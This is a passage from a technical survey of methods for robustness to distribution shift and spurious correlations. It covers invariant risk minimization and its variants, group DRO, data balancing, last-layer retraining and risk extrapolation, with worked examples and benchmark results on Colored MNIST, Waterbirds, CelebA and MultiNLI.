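The expression in square brackets doesn't depend on s. If the equation holds at both s = 10 and s = 20, then 10 times the bracket equals 20 times the bracket, so the bracket must be zero and b must be zero too. With b = 0, the bracket reduces to a(1 − a), so a is either 0 or 1. The total risk is 60 for a = 0 and 30 for a = 1, so minimizing it gives a = 1.

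Both environments are necessary for this result. With only s = 10, the equation describes an ellipse in the plane of a and b, and every point on it satisfies the condition, including the ERM solution for that environment, a = 1/11 and b = 10/11. The ellipses for s = 10 and s = 20 intersect only at (0, 0) and (1, 0).

At (1, 0) the gradient is not zero. Its second entry is −2s, so raising b above zero would reduce the risk in both environments, and ordinary training would do so. The invariance condition prevents this because once the predictor includes X₂, the best scale for its predictions differs between the two environments.

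With a finite λ, the solution is approximate. For λ = 1,000, the minimum of the IRMv1 objective is at about a = 0.92 and b = 0.23, so X₂ still has considerable influence. Even for λ = 1,000,000, b is about 0.026. Convergence is slow because the two ellipses touch at (1, 0) instead of crossing, so nearby points on one ellipse almost satisfy the equation of the other. In Arjovsky and colleagues' sample program, the penalty has 100,000 times the weight of the risk.

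A large λ also makes training harder because the objective is not convex and has a second local minimum close to a = b = 0. Training that starts near this minimum can get stuck there and produce a nearly useless predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the result therefore depends on the starting point.

They also tested IRMv1 on larger versions of this example, in which X₁ and X₂ each had ten components. Some versions added a hidden variable that influenced X₁, X₂ and Y, and some mixed the components so that no single input was a cause or an effect. Across the eight versions, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most variables, which gave small errors on the effects of Y but large ones on its causes.

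### Training with minibatches

Neural networks learn from minibatches, small random samples of the training data, and squaring a derivative estimated from one minibatch makes the penalty too large on average. Suppose the true derivative in an environment is 0, but sampling noise makes each minibatch estimate either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The squared estimate is always 1, although the true penalty is 0. If we instead multiply the estimates from two independent minibatches, the product is +1 half of the time and −1 the other half, so it averages 0. In general, the product of estimates from two independent minibatches equals the square of the true derivative on average.

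One training step of IRMv1 runs as follows:

```
total = 0
for each training environment e:
    draw two separate minibatches, A and B, from e
    risk = average loss of Φ on A and B together
    gA = derivative with respect to w, at w = 1,
         of the average loss of w·Φ on A
    gB = the same derivative on B
    total = total + risk + λ · gA · gB
adjust the weights of Φ to reduce total
```

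The last line differentiates gA and gB, which are already derivatives. Standard software does this automatically. The program needs an environment label for each example and otherwise differs little from ordinary training.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, an image dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits. They made each example in three steps:

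1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25% to obtain the final label.
3. Color the digit green if the final label is 0 and red if it is 1, but use the wrong color with a probability that depends on the environment.

That probability is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Color therefore predicts the label well in training but is usually wrong in the test environment.

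The flipped labels make color a better predictor than shape in the training data. A model that recognizes every digit is still wrong whenever the second step flipped the label, so its accuracy is 75% in every environment. No model that ignores color can do better on new images, so an invariant predictor can reach at most 75%. Color is assigned from the final label, after any flip, and predicts it correctly for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, it is correct for only 10%. A model could exceed 75% there by reversing the color rule, but the training data contain no evidence for doing so.

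Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on this task and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ceiling without color | 75 | 75 |

ERM relied mostly on color. The best rule that uses both shape and color is right on 85% of the training images, so ERM's additional 2.4 points of training accuracy probably come from memorizing individual examples. IRM's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test. The grayscale model is an oracle, because removing the color by hand requires knowing in advance which feature is spurious. Without this knowledge, IRM came within about 6 points of the grayscale model's test accuracy. IRM's accuracy still fell by 4 points from training to test, which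 suggests that it relied on color to some extent.

The penalty can distinguish the two kinds of rule by whether their confidence matches their accuracy in each environment. A model that uses only color and predicts with 85% confidence, the correct figure for the pooled data, is overconfident in the first environment, where it is right 80% of the time, and underconfident in the second, where it is right 90% of the time. The derivative of the risk with respect to w is about +0.087 in the first and −0.087 in the second, so the penalty is positive in both. A model that uses only shape and predicts with 75% confidence has a penalty of zero in both. The color model still has the lower risk, so λ must exceed about 19 before the shape model has the lower total of risk and weighted penalty.

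To see how invariant the trained networks were, Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's score, separately for each environment. For an invariant predictor, the curves would coincide. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's, but they diverged at extreme scores. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this is because few images receive such scores.

Colored MNIST is designed to meet the assumptions of IRM. The link between shape and label is identical in all three environments, while the link between color and label differs between the two used for training. The result therefore shows that IRMv1 can find an invariant feature in images when one exists and the spurious feature's link to the label varies across the training environments. It is not evidence of how often real datasets meet these conditions.

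### IRM games and meta-learning

Many researchers have since modified IRMv1. One reason is that IRM can be sensitive to scaling, parameterization and optimization, as the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. Another is that IRMv1 is restricted to a fixed linear classifier.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) removes the restriction by treating each environment as a player in a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of these classifiers. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the risk in its own environment. The game is in a Nash equilibrium when no environment could lower its risk by changing only its own classifier.

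Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages found at these equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of the allowed classifiers are also allowed. This holds because any player can set the average to any allowed classifier u by changing only its own classifier. With two environments and classifiers w₁ and w₂, for example, setting w₁ to 2u − w₂ makes the average equal to u. If no such change reduces the risk in either environment, the average is already optimal in both.

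Suppose X₂ is the only feature in the running example. The best coefficient is 0.952 at s = 10 and 0.976 at s = 20. Each turn moves the average to one of these values, and the next turn moves it back. One coefficient therefore falls by about 0.046 in every round while the other rises by the same amount, so the game never settles. If X₁ is the only feature, the best coefficient is 1 in both environments and the game reaches an equilibrium at once.

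The experiments showed a similar oscillation. On a version of the color test with pictures of clothing, training accuracy alternated between about 88%, when the model relied on color, and about 75%, when it hardly used color. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. Choosing when to stop this way requires knowing that the less accurate state is better, which is obvious in this test but may not be in other problems. No theorem guarantees that taking turns leads to an equilibrium in such games.

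On Colored MNIST, the better of their two versions of the game reached 59.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 62.8% for IRMv1 in their own runs. The game's accuracy varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points compared with 9.6 for IRMv1. On the clothing pictures, the better version reached 70.2% and IRMv1 reached 55.3%.

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, keep both levels of the original problem. For each environment, their method takes a trial training step on that environment's data and measures the adjusted model's loss on the others. It then updates the original model so that these trial steps lead to low losses. A second term penalizes differences among the losses. Training therefore favors features for which learning from one hospital also helps at another. Bae and colleagues describe this as solving the IRM problem without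 simplification. That seems too strong, because a few gradient steps do not find the best classifier in each environment. They report better test accuracy than IRMv1, which they found performs worse when each environment has little data.

### Matching gradients and Hessians

Another family of methods compares the environments' gradients with one another. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, show how these methods relate to IRMv1. Let gₑ be the gradient of the risk in environment e with respect to all the weights of the final classifier, and let Hₑ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the risk curves. With K environments, and with ḡ and H̄ for the averages, the penalties are

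- IRMv1: (1/K) Σₑ ‖gₑ‖²
- gradient matching: (1/K) Σₑ ‖gₑ − ḡ‖²
- Hessian matching: (1/K) Σₑ ‖Hₑ − H̄‖²

The first penalty is stricter than the one by Arjovsky and colleagues, which uses only the derivative with respect to a common scale factor. The first penalty exceeds the gradient-matching penalty by ‖ḡ‖², so the two are equal wherever the average gradient is zero. This happens at the ERM solution of the running example, where the derivative with respect to b is +0.625 at s = 10 and −0.625 at s = 20. Ordinary training stops there because the derivatives average to zero, but both penalties are positive because the derivatives differ.

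With squared error and a linear classifier, the Hessian depends only on the features, not on Y. If X₁ is the only feature, the Hessian equals 2s, which is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. Hessian matching therefore penalizes X₁ even though its relation to Y is invariant. Marginal matching has the same flaw. Chen and colleagues point out that Deep CORAL, a marginal matching method that matches feature covariances, is approximately a form of Hessian matching.

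They place *Fishr* (2021) in the same category. It computes the variance of the gradient over the training examples in each environment and matches these variances across environments. To simplify the computation, it uses only the diagonal of the gradients' covariance matrix and ignores the gradients in the feature extractor. In the running example, the correct predictor Ŷ = X₁ has a gradient variance of 4s², which is 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other, so Fishr would penalize it too.

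Chen and colleagues' method matches both gradients and Hessians, computing them from exact formulas. They tested it on five image datasets, choosing settings with held-out data from the test environment. Its average accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 71.2% for Fishr and 69.2% for ERM. About two thirds of the gain over ERM came from Colored MNIST.

Their theory also covers fewer cases than IRM is meant to handle. It bounds the error in a new environment, assuming that environment is a mixture of the training environments. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But this requires many components, and Colored MNIST has only two training environments. And no mixture of the environments with s = 10 and s = 20 resembles one in which X₂ is always one million.

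### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, address training environments that are too similar. They prove that, for a given bound on how fast the derivative can change, the IRMv1 penalty must be small whenever the training risk is small. A model that uses a spurious feature to fit all its training environments closely can therefore pass as invariant.

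Yoshida and Slavakis penalize the model as if it had also been trained on more extreme environments. The idea comes from risk extrapolation, which combines the environments' risks with weights that sum to 1 but may be negative. Weights of 2 and −1, for example, exaggerate the difference between two environments. This works for risks because the risk on a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their risks. The IRMv1 penalty lacks this property because it averages the derivative over the examples and then squares the result. Yoshida and Slavakis instead square each example's derivative before averaging. One of their two methods then uses the weights that make the combined penalty largest, and the other adds the variance of the penalties across environments.

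After the reversal, the penalty is zero only if the derivative is zero for every example, so noise in Y increases the penalty. In the running example, the predictor Ŷ = X₁ has a penalty of 0 under IRMv1, but 400 and 1,600 in the two environments under the new version. A predictor that always outputs 0 has no penalty under either version, so too large a λ with the new penalty would favor this useless predictor over the invariant one.

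Yoshida and Slavakis tested the methods on a variant of the running example with five causes and five effects of Y. They measured the average squared error of the weights on the causes, which should all equal 1. When the standard deviations that distinguish the two environments were 0.2 and 1, the error was 0.80 for IRMv1 and 0.22 for the better of the new methods. When they were 0.2 and 0.6, the errors were 1.42 and 1.01. In this harder case, both methods did worse than setting all these weights to zero, which would give an error of exactly 1.

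The variance method raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%, using a larger network than in the original experiment. It reached 75.9% on PACS, a dataset of objects in different visual styles, compared with 75.5% for IRMv1 and 76.7% for ERM.

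## Worst-group accuracy and the methods that aim at it

Worst-group methods have a more direct goal than IRM. They take the groups in the training data as given and try to make the model accurate on all of them, whether or not the features relate to the answer in the same way in each group. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group and so favour the wrong model. Suppose one group makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%. Model A is right on 99% of the majority and 20% of the minority, so its average accuracy is 95.05%. Model B is right on 94% of the majority and 90% of the minority, for an average of 93.8%. Choosing by average accuracy favours model A, which fails on four out of five minority cases. If the two groups became equally common, A's average accuracy would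 fall to 59.5%, while B's would be 92%.

### The group DRO objective and algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted group DRO to large neural networks. With P_g for the distribution of group g, the objective is to

minimize max_g E_{P_g}[ℓ(f(X), Y)] over f.

Group DRO is a special case of distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the highest risk over a chosen set of possible test distributions. In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of the groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so no mixture can have a higher risk than the worst group alone. A larger set would cover more kinds of change, but it could optimize the model for implausible distributions.

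Training requires a group label for every example, but the model doesn't need one at test time. The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, with weights that add up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on this example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
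4. Adjust the model's parameters θ by a gradient step in proportion to the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, the loss is 0.1 on the majority and 2 on the minority, and η_q is 0.1. A draw from the minority multiplies its weight by e^0.2, which gives 0.61, or 0.55 after dividing by the sum of the weights. If the losses stayed the same, the minority's weight would reach 0.87 after ten draws from each group. In practice, the larger gradient steps reduce the minority's loss. If it drops below the majority's, the minority's weight starts to fall.

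An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They prove that, for convex losses, the gap between their algorithm's worst-group risk and the lowest possible one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, although the algorithm behaved well in the experiments. It takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

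### Results on birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets:

- Waterbirds, which they built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The 4,795 training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
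- MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to tell whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have a second sentence that contains such a word and follows from the first.

They fine-tuned pretrained networks in three ways: with standard settings until the networks fit the training data, with a much stronger penalty on large weights (an ℓ₂ penalty), and with early stopping. The table shows test accuracy in percent:

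| Dataset | Training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
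| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that it brought no improvement in this setting is therefore too strong. With early stopping, the gains over ERM were much larger on all three datasets, and average accuracy was at most 3 points lower.

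### Why group DRO needs regularization

The networks in these experiments are overparameterized, meaning they have enough capacity to fit every training example. With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. A network that fits all the training data perfectly is optimal under both objectives. When every training loss is close to zero, there is no high-loss group to give more weight to. The gradients are also close to zero, so changing the group weights has almost no effect.

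The network can reach this point by memorizing the 56 waterbirds on land instead of learning what distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Its errors then appear only on new images. The problem is therefore the gap between training and test accuracy, which can be small on average and large for a rare group.

Regularization limits how closely a model fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and to 0.1 for CelebA. For early stopping, they trained for one pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and for three passes instead of 20 on MultiNLI. Under the strong penalty, no model could fit all of Waterbirds, so each method made some training errors. On the worst group, training accuracy was only 35.7% with ERM but 97.5% with group DRO. This explains why regularization made ERM worse on rare groups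 and group DRO better. On MultiNLI, however, stronger weight penalties left worst-group accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group fell by 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen by validation. With C = 2, the added term is 0.27 for 56 examples and 0.03 for 3,498, so the algorithm gives more weight to the smaller group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and reduced average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

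The group labels do not have to be exact. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Balancing the groups

A simpler approach gives each group a fixed weight, usually in inverse proportion to its size. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting gives the same model as group DRO, but finding the weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such a weighting may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, the highest loss is 0.6 for the group DRO solution and 1.0 for the model produced by any fixed weighting.

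In their experiments, sampling each group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO after tuning. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%).

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this kind of reweighting with subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent, including results for the WILDS dataset of online comments, CivilComments:

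| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

On every dataset except MultiNLI, the three methods that use group labels in training performed about equally well, and subsampling was about seven times faster per pass than group DRO. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO led ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, but here it led by less than 2 points and about 7 points. A likely reason is the wider search over settings here, which suggests that much of the original lead came from a poorly tuned baseline.

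This tuning depended on group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average across datasets of 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

They suggest that group DRO did better on MultiNLI because negation words appear in only a small share of the sentences. The network still needs other features to do well on the rest, and balancing the groups discards much of the data it could learn them from. Subsampling would leave about 9,100 of more than 206,000 sentence pairs.

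Subsampling depends less on regularization than group DRO does. Without early stopping or a strong weight penalty, its worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average, compared with 10.3 for group DRO. A network that can fit every example will eventually fit them all, whatever their weights, but subsampling removes most of the majority examples. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains the benefit theoretically for linear classifiers that maximize the margin between classes. These classifiers' positions depend on extreme examples, and a large group tends to contain more of them. The paper proves that balancing the groups can therefore reduce worst-group error when extreme values are relatively common.

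### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network trained by ERM may already have the features it needs. On a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network could recognize the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

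Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), first trains a network by ERM on all the training data, without group labels. It then replaces the last layer with one fitted to a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. This second step is a logistic regression on fixed features and takes little time. In the main experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues used balanced samples of the validation data, repeated the regression ten times with different samples and averaged the results.

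DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. The DFR paper cites 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% for group DRO. DFR did about as well as group DRO on three datasets and somewhat worse on MultiNLI, without any group labels in the training set. But it had an advantage on Waterbirds, where the validation set pairs each kind of bird equally often with land and water. The other methods used this more balanced data only to choose settings, while DFR also fitted its last layer to it.

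The method can work only if ERM has learned the relevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The object determined the correct answer. When the object was a car or a truck, a new last layer could recover it accurately if the digit matched the answer in 99% of the training images, but not if it matched in all of them. Medical images may be a harder test. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy on them but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

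### Worst-group methods in 2025 and 2026

Group DRO and DFR remain standard baselines. *SAGE* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 92.9% for DFR and 89.9% for group DRO on Waterbirds, and 88.3% for DFR and 88.9% for group DRO on CelebA. DFR's figures are identical to those from 2022, so they don't independently confirm the original results, but they do show that the method is still competitive on these benchmarks. Early stopping is still important for group DRO, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls the early-stopped version the most competitive variant.

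Some researchers had found that last-layer retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data was not balanced by group. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out data had the same mix of groups as the training data, and a large improvement when the groups were better balanced. These results did not support their initial hypothesis that retraining helps because it uses examples the network has not already fitted. Two methods that appeared to work without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong.

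The choice of features can be improved too. Logistic regression usually penalizes large weights, which favours features with a large variance. If a background feature varies five times as much as a feature of the bird, it needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect, so a penalty on the squared weight is 25 times smaller. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) remove this advantage in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This needs no group labels, and they report that it can also improve DFR.

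Results are less encouraging when minority examples are very scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods with little data and very strong spurious correlations in both the training and validation sets. Group DRO and DFR generally did worse than methods that use explanations of the model's decisions. The most consistent method adds training images altered just enough to change the model's answer. The comparison is not entirely fair to group DRO, because Delzer and Bender applied it to an already biased model instead of using it from the start. They also found that choosing between models became unreliable with so few minority examples in the validation set, and this finding applies more widely. Sagawa and colleagues had warned of this problem, though their own Waterbirds validation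 set avoided it by being balanced.

Researchers have also begun to use group DRO with large language models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that group DRO reduced group losses compared with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.3-70B, and that a modified version reduced them by another 34.4% on average.

### What the objective does not require

Group DRO does not require the relation between features and answer to be the same in every group. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different disease rates, each hospital can be treated as a group. The shadow is missing in 10% of sick patients and present in 10% of healthy ones, so the rule "sick if there is a shadow" has an error rate of 10% at both hospitals. No other rule based on the shadow has a lower error rate at either hospital, so group DRO with a 0–1 loss would select this rule, although invariant prediction rejects the shadow.

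Requiring the probability of each answer given the features to be equal across groups would make little sense when the groups are defined by the answer and another attribute, because every example in a group has the same answer. The probabilities can match between waterbirds on land and landbirds on water only if the features separate the two kinds of bird perfectly. Group DRO doesn't require them to match because it compares only the groups' losses.

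The objective also contains no term for a group that is absent from training. If all cows in the training pictures stand on grass and all camels on sand, a model that classifies by landscape alone makes no errors in either group. Its worst-group risk is as low as possible, so group DRO does not favor a model that recognizes the animals, even though the landscape model would misclassify a cow on a beach.

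Worst-group accuracy can fall even when every group is present in training, if the distribution within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests DFR on datasets where the minority examples differ between training and test. Worst-group accuracy was 89.2% on the altered Waterbirds, but only 50.3% on CelebA and 28.0% on a version of Colored MNIST. Changing the mixture of training groups can change how common blond men are in CelebA, but not what their pictures look like.

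## Interpolation and extrapolation: which test distributions each objective covers

Group DRO and IRM prepare a model for different test distributions. To compare them, we can write both as versions of one problem. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, state it as

minimize max R_P(f) over f, with the maximum taken over all P in a set F,

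where F contains the test distributions that might occur and R_P(f) is the risk of f on P. A larger F covers more possible changes, but the predictor then has to do without any feature that fails badly somewhere in the set.

### Four sets of test distributions

The objectives differ in what F contains:

- ERM: a single distribution, the mixture of environments in the proportions of the training data.
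- Group DRO: every mixture of the given groups, Σ λ_g P_g, with weights λ_g that are at least 0 and add up to 1.
- Risk extrapolation: the same combinations, except that weights may be negative, down to a chosen limit.
- IRM: every environment that results from an intervention which leaves the average of Y given its causes unchanged, with the limits on noise and causal loops described earlier.

Interpolation means doing well on mixtures of the training environments or groups, and extrapolation means doing well on anything else. In the running example, a linear predictor has the same risk at s = 15 as on an equal mixture of s = 10 and s = 20, because its risk is a constant plus a multiple of s. The s = 15 environment is not itself a mixture of the other two, though, because a mixture of two different Gaussians is not Gaussian.

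The entry for IRM describes what it covers when it succeeds. IRM looks for a predictor that is invariant across the training environments, without computing a maximum over interventions. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all allowed interventions exactly when it has the lowest worst-case risk over them, and exactly when it predicts from the direct causes of Y alone. The recovery theorems add the assumptions needed to get from invariance across the training environments to invariance across all allowed interventions.

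Group DRO's set includes some test distributions that IRM's set excludes. Suppose the disease causes the shadow on the X-ray at the two hospitals where 20% and 40% of patients have it. Group DRO with hospitals as groups covers a third hospital with a rate of 30% and the same kinds of patients. IRM's set excludes this hospital because a different disease rate changes the average of Y.

### Why a worst-case objective does not find the invariant predictor

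It might seem that minimizing the highest training risk would be enough to make a model drop unstable features. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that it is not, using their Proposition 2. The proposition concerns objectives of the form

minimize max_e [Rᵉ(f) − r_e] over f,

where each r_e is a constant baseline that keeps a noisy environment from dominating the rest. With all baselines at zero, this is group DRO with the environments as groups. The proposition says that, under standard smoothness and regularity conditions, any solution is a stationary point of Σ λ_e Rᵉ(f) for some weights λ_e that are at least 0. In other words, the gradient of a weighted ERM objective is zero there.

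The proof introduces a number M and minimizes it subject to Rᵉ(f) − r_e ≤ M in every environment. The Lagrangian of this problem is

M + Σ λ_e (Rᵉ(f) − r_e − M).

At a solution, the Lagrangian's derivatives with respect to f and M are both zero, so Σ λ_e ∇Rᵉ(f) = 0 and the weights λ_e add up to 1. An environment gets a positive weight only if its term equals the maximum. Worst-case training therefore behaves like ordinary training on a weighted mix of the hardest environments.

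In the running example, the risk of Ŷ = aX₁ + bX₂ is s[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b², as derived earlier. This never falls as s rises, so the environment with s = 20 is the hardest for practically every predictor and gets all the weight. Group DRO amounts to ERM on that environment alone, which gives a = 1/21 and b = 20/21, or

Ŷ = 0.048X₁ + 0.952X₂.

No other choice of weights would lead to Ŷ = X₁. At a = 1 and b = 0, the derivative of the risk with respect to b is −20 in one environment and −40 in the other, and nonnegative weights cannot make them cancel. Baselines don't help, since they only change which weights apply. With the variance of Y as the baseline (20 in one environment and 40 in the other), all the weight moves to s = 10 and the solution becomes Ŷ = 0.091X₁ + 0.909X₂.

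Arjovsky and colleagues' conclusion that robust learning "would never discover the desired invariance" is true of the example but depends on the training environments. If we add a third environment with s = 10 and X₂ fixed at 100, relying on X₂ produces large training errors, and group DRO selects roughly Ŷ = 0.97X₁ + 0.03X₂, with a worst training risk of 18.8. This is close to the invariant predictor, although an intervention setting X₂ to one million would still shift the prediction by about 30,000. We can also conclude less about neural networks from the proposition, because a stationary point need not be a minimum when the loss isn't convex.

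### Risk extrapolation

If weights of at least 0 cannot produce the invariant predictor, negative ones might. Krueger and colleagues allow every weight to fall to a limit λ_min, which may be below zero, while the weights still add up to 1. With m environments, the worst case has a closed form:

(1 − mλ_min) max_e Rᵉ(f) + λ_min Σₑ Rᵉ(f).

They call this objective minimax risk extrapolation. At λ_min = 0 it is group DRO. With two environments and λ_min = −1, the harder one gets a weight of 2 and the easier one a weight of −1, so the objective equals the higher risk plus the gap between the two risks. Lowering λ_min makes the gap count for more, until in the limit the risks have to be equal. Their second version, which they found simpler and more stable, penalizes the variance of the risks directly:

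Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f)).

On Colored MNIST this works as intended. In a mixture of the training environments, color agrees with the label for 80% to 90% of the images, but weights of 8 and −7 give exactly the 10% of the test environment, since 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1. (Weights of 10 and −9 would give −10%, which shows that some of these combinations are not real distributions.)

The set can favor a rule that uses only shape over one that uses only color without including the test environment. The color rule has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, and the shape rule has an error rate of 25% in both. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the color rule's combined error is 0.3 − 0.05, or 25%, the same as the shape rule's. If the lower limit on the weights is below −0.5, the shape rule has the lower worst-case error, and it keeps its 75% accuracy in the test environment.

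Krueger and colleagues confirmed the pattern with the networks and settings from the original IRM experiment. Group DRO over the two environments reached 22.3% test accuracy, little better than ERM's 17.1%. Minimax risk extrapolation reached 66.1%, IRM 66.9% and the variance penalty 68.7%. These results are weak evidence for ranking the last three methods, because the differences are small and some settings were tuned on the test environment.

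In the running example, however, extrapolation increases the reliance on X₂. A weight of 1 + k on s = 20 and −k on s = 10 gives the risk at s = 20 + 10k. Weights of 2 and −1 therefore correspond to s = 30 and lead to Ŷ = 0.032X₁ + 0.968X₂, which relies on X₂ even more than group DRO does. The reverse weights, 2 on s = 10 and −1 on s = 20, correspond to s = 0, where the best predictor would not use X₂. But the objective takes the worst case, which is always the larger s.

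Requiring exactly equal risks moves the predictor all the way to Ŷ = X₂. The risks at s = 10 and s = 20 are equal only if the expression in square brackets is zero, which requires b = 1 and a = 0. The risk of Ŷ = X₂ is 1 in both environments because X₂ differs from Y by noise with variance 1 in each. The invariant predictor Ŷ = X₁ does not meet the requirement, since its risks are 10 and 20, even though no predictor that uses only X₁ has lower risk.

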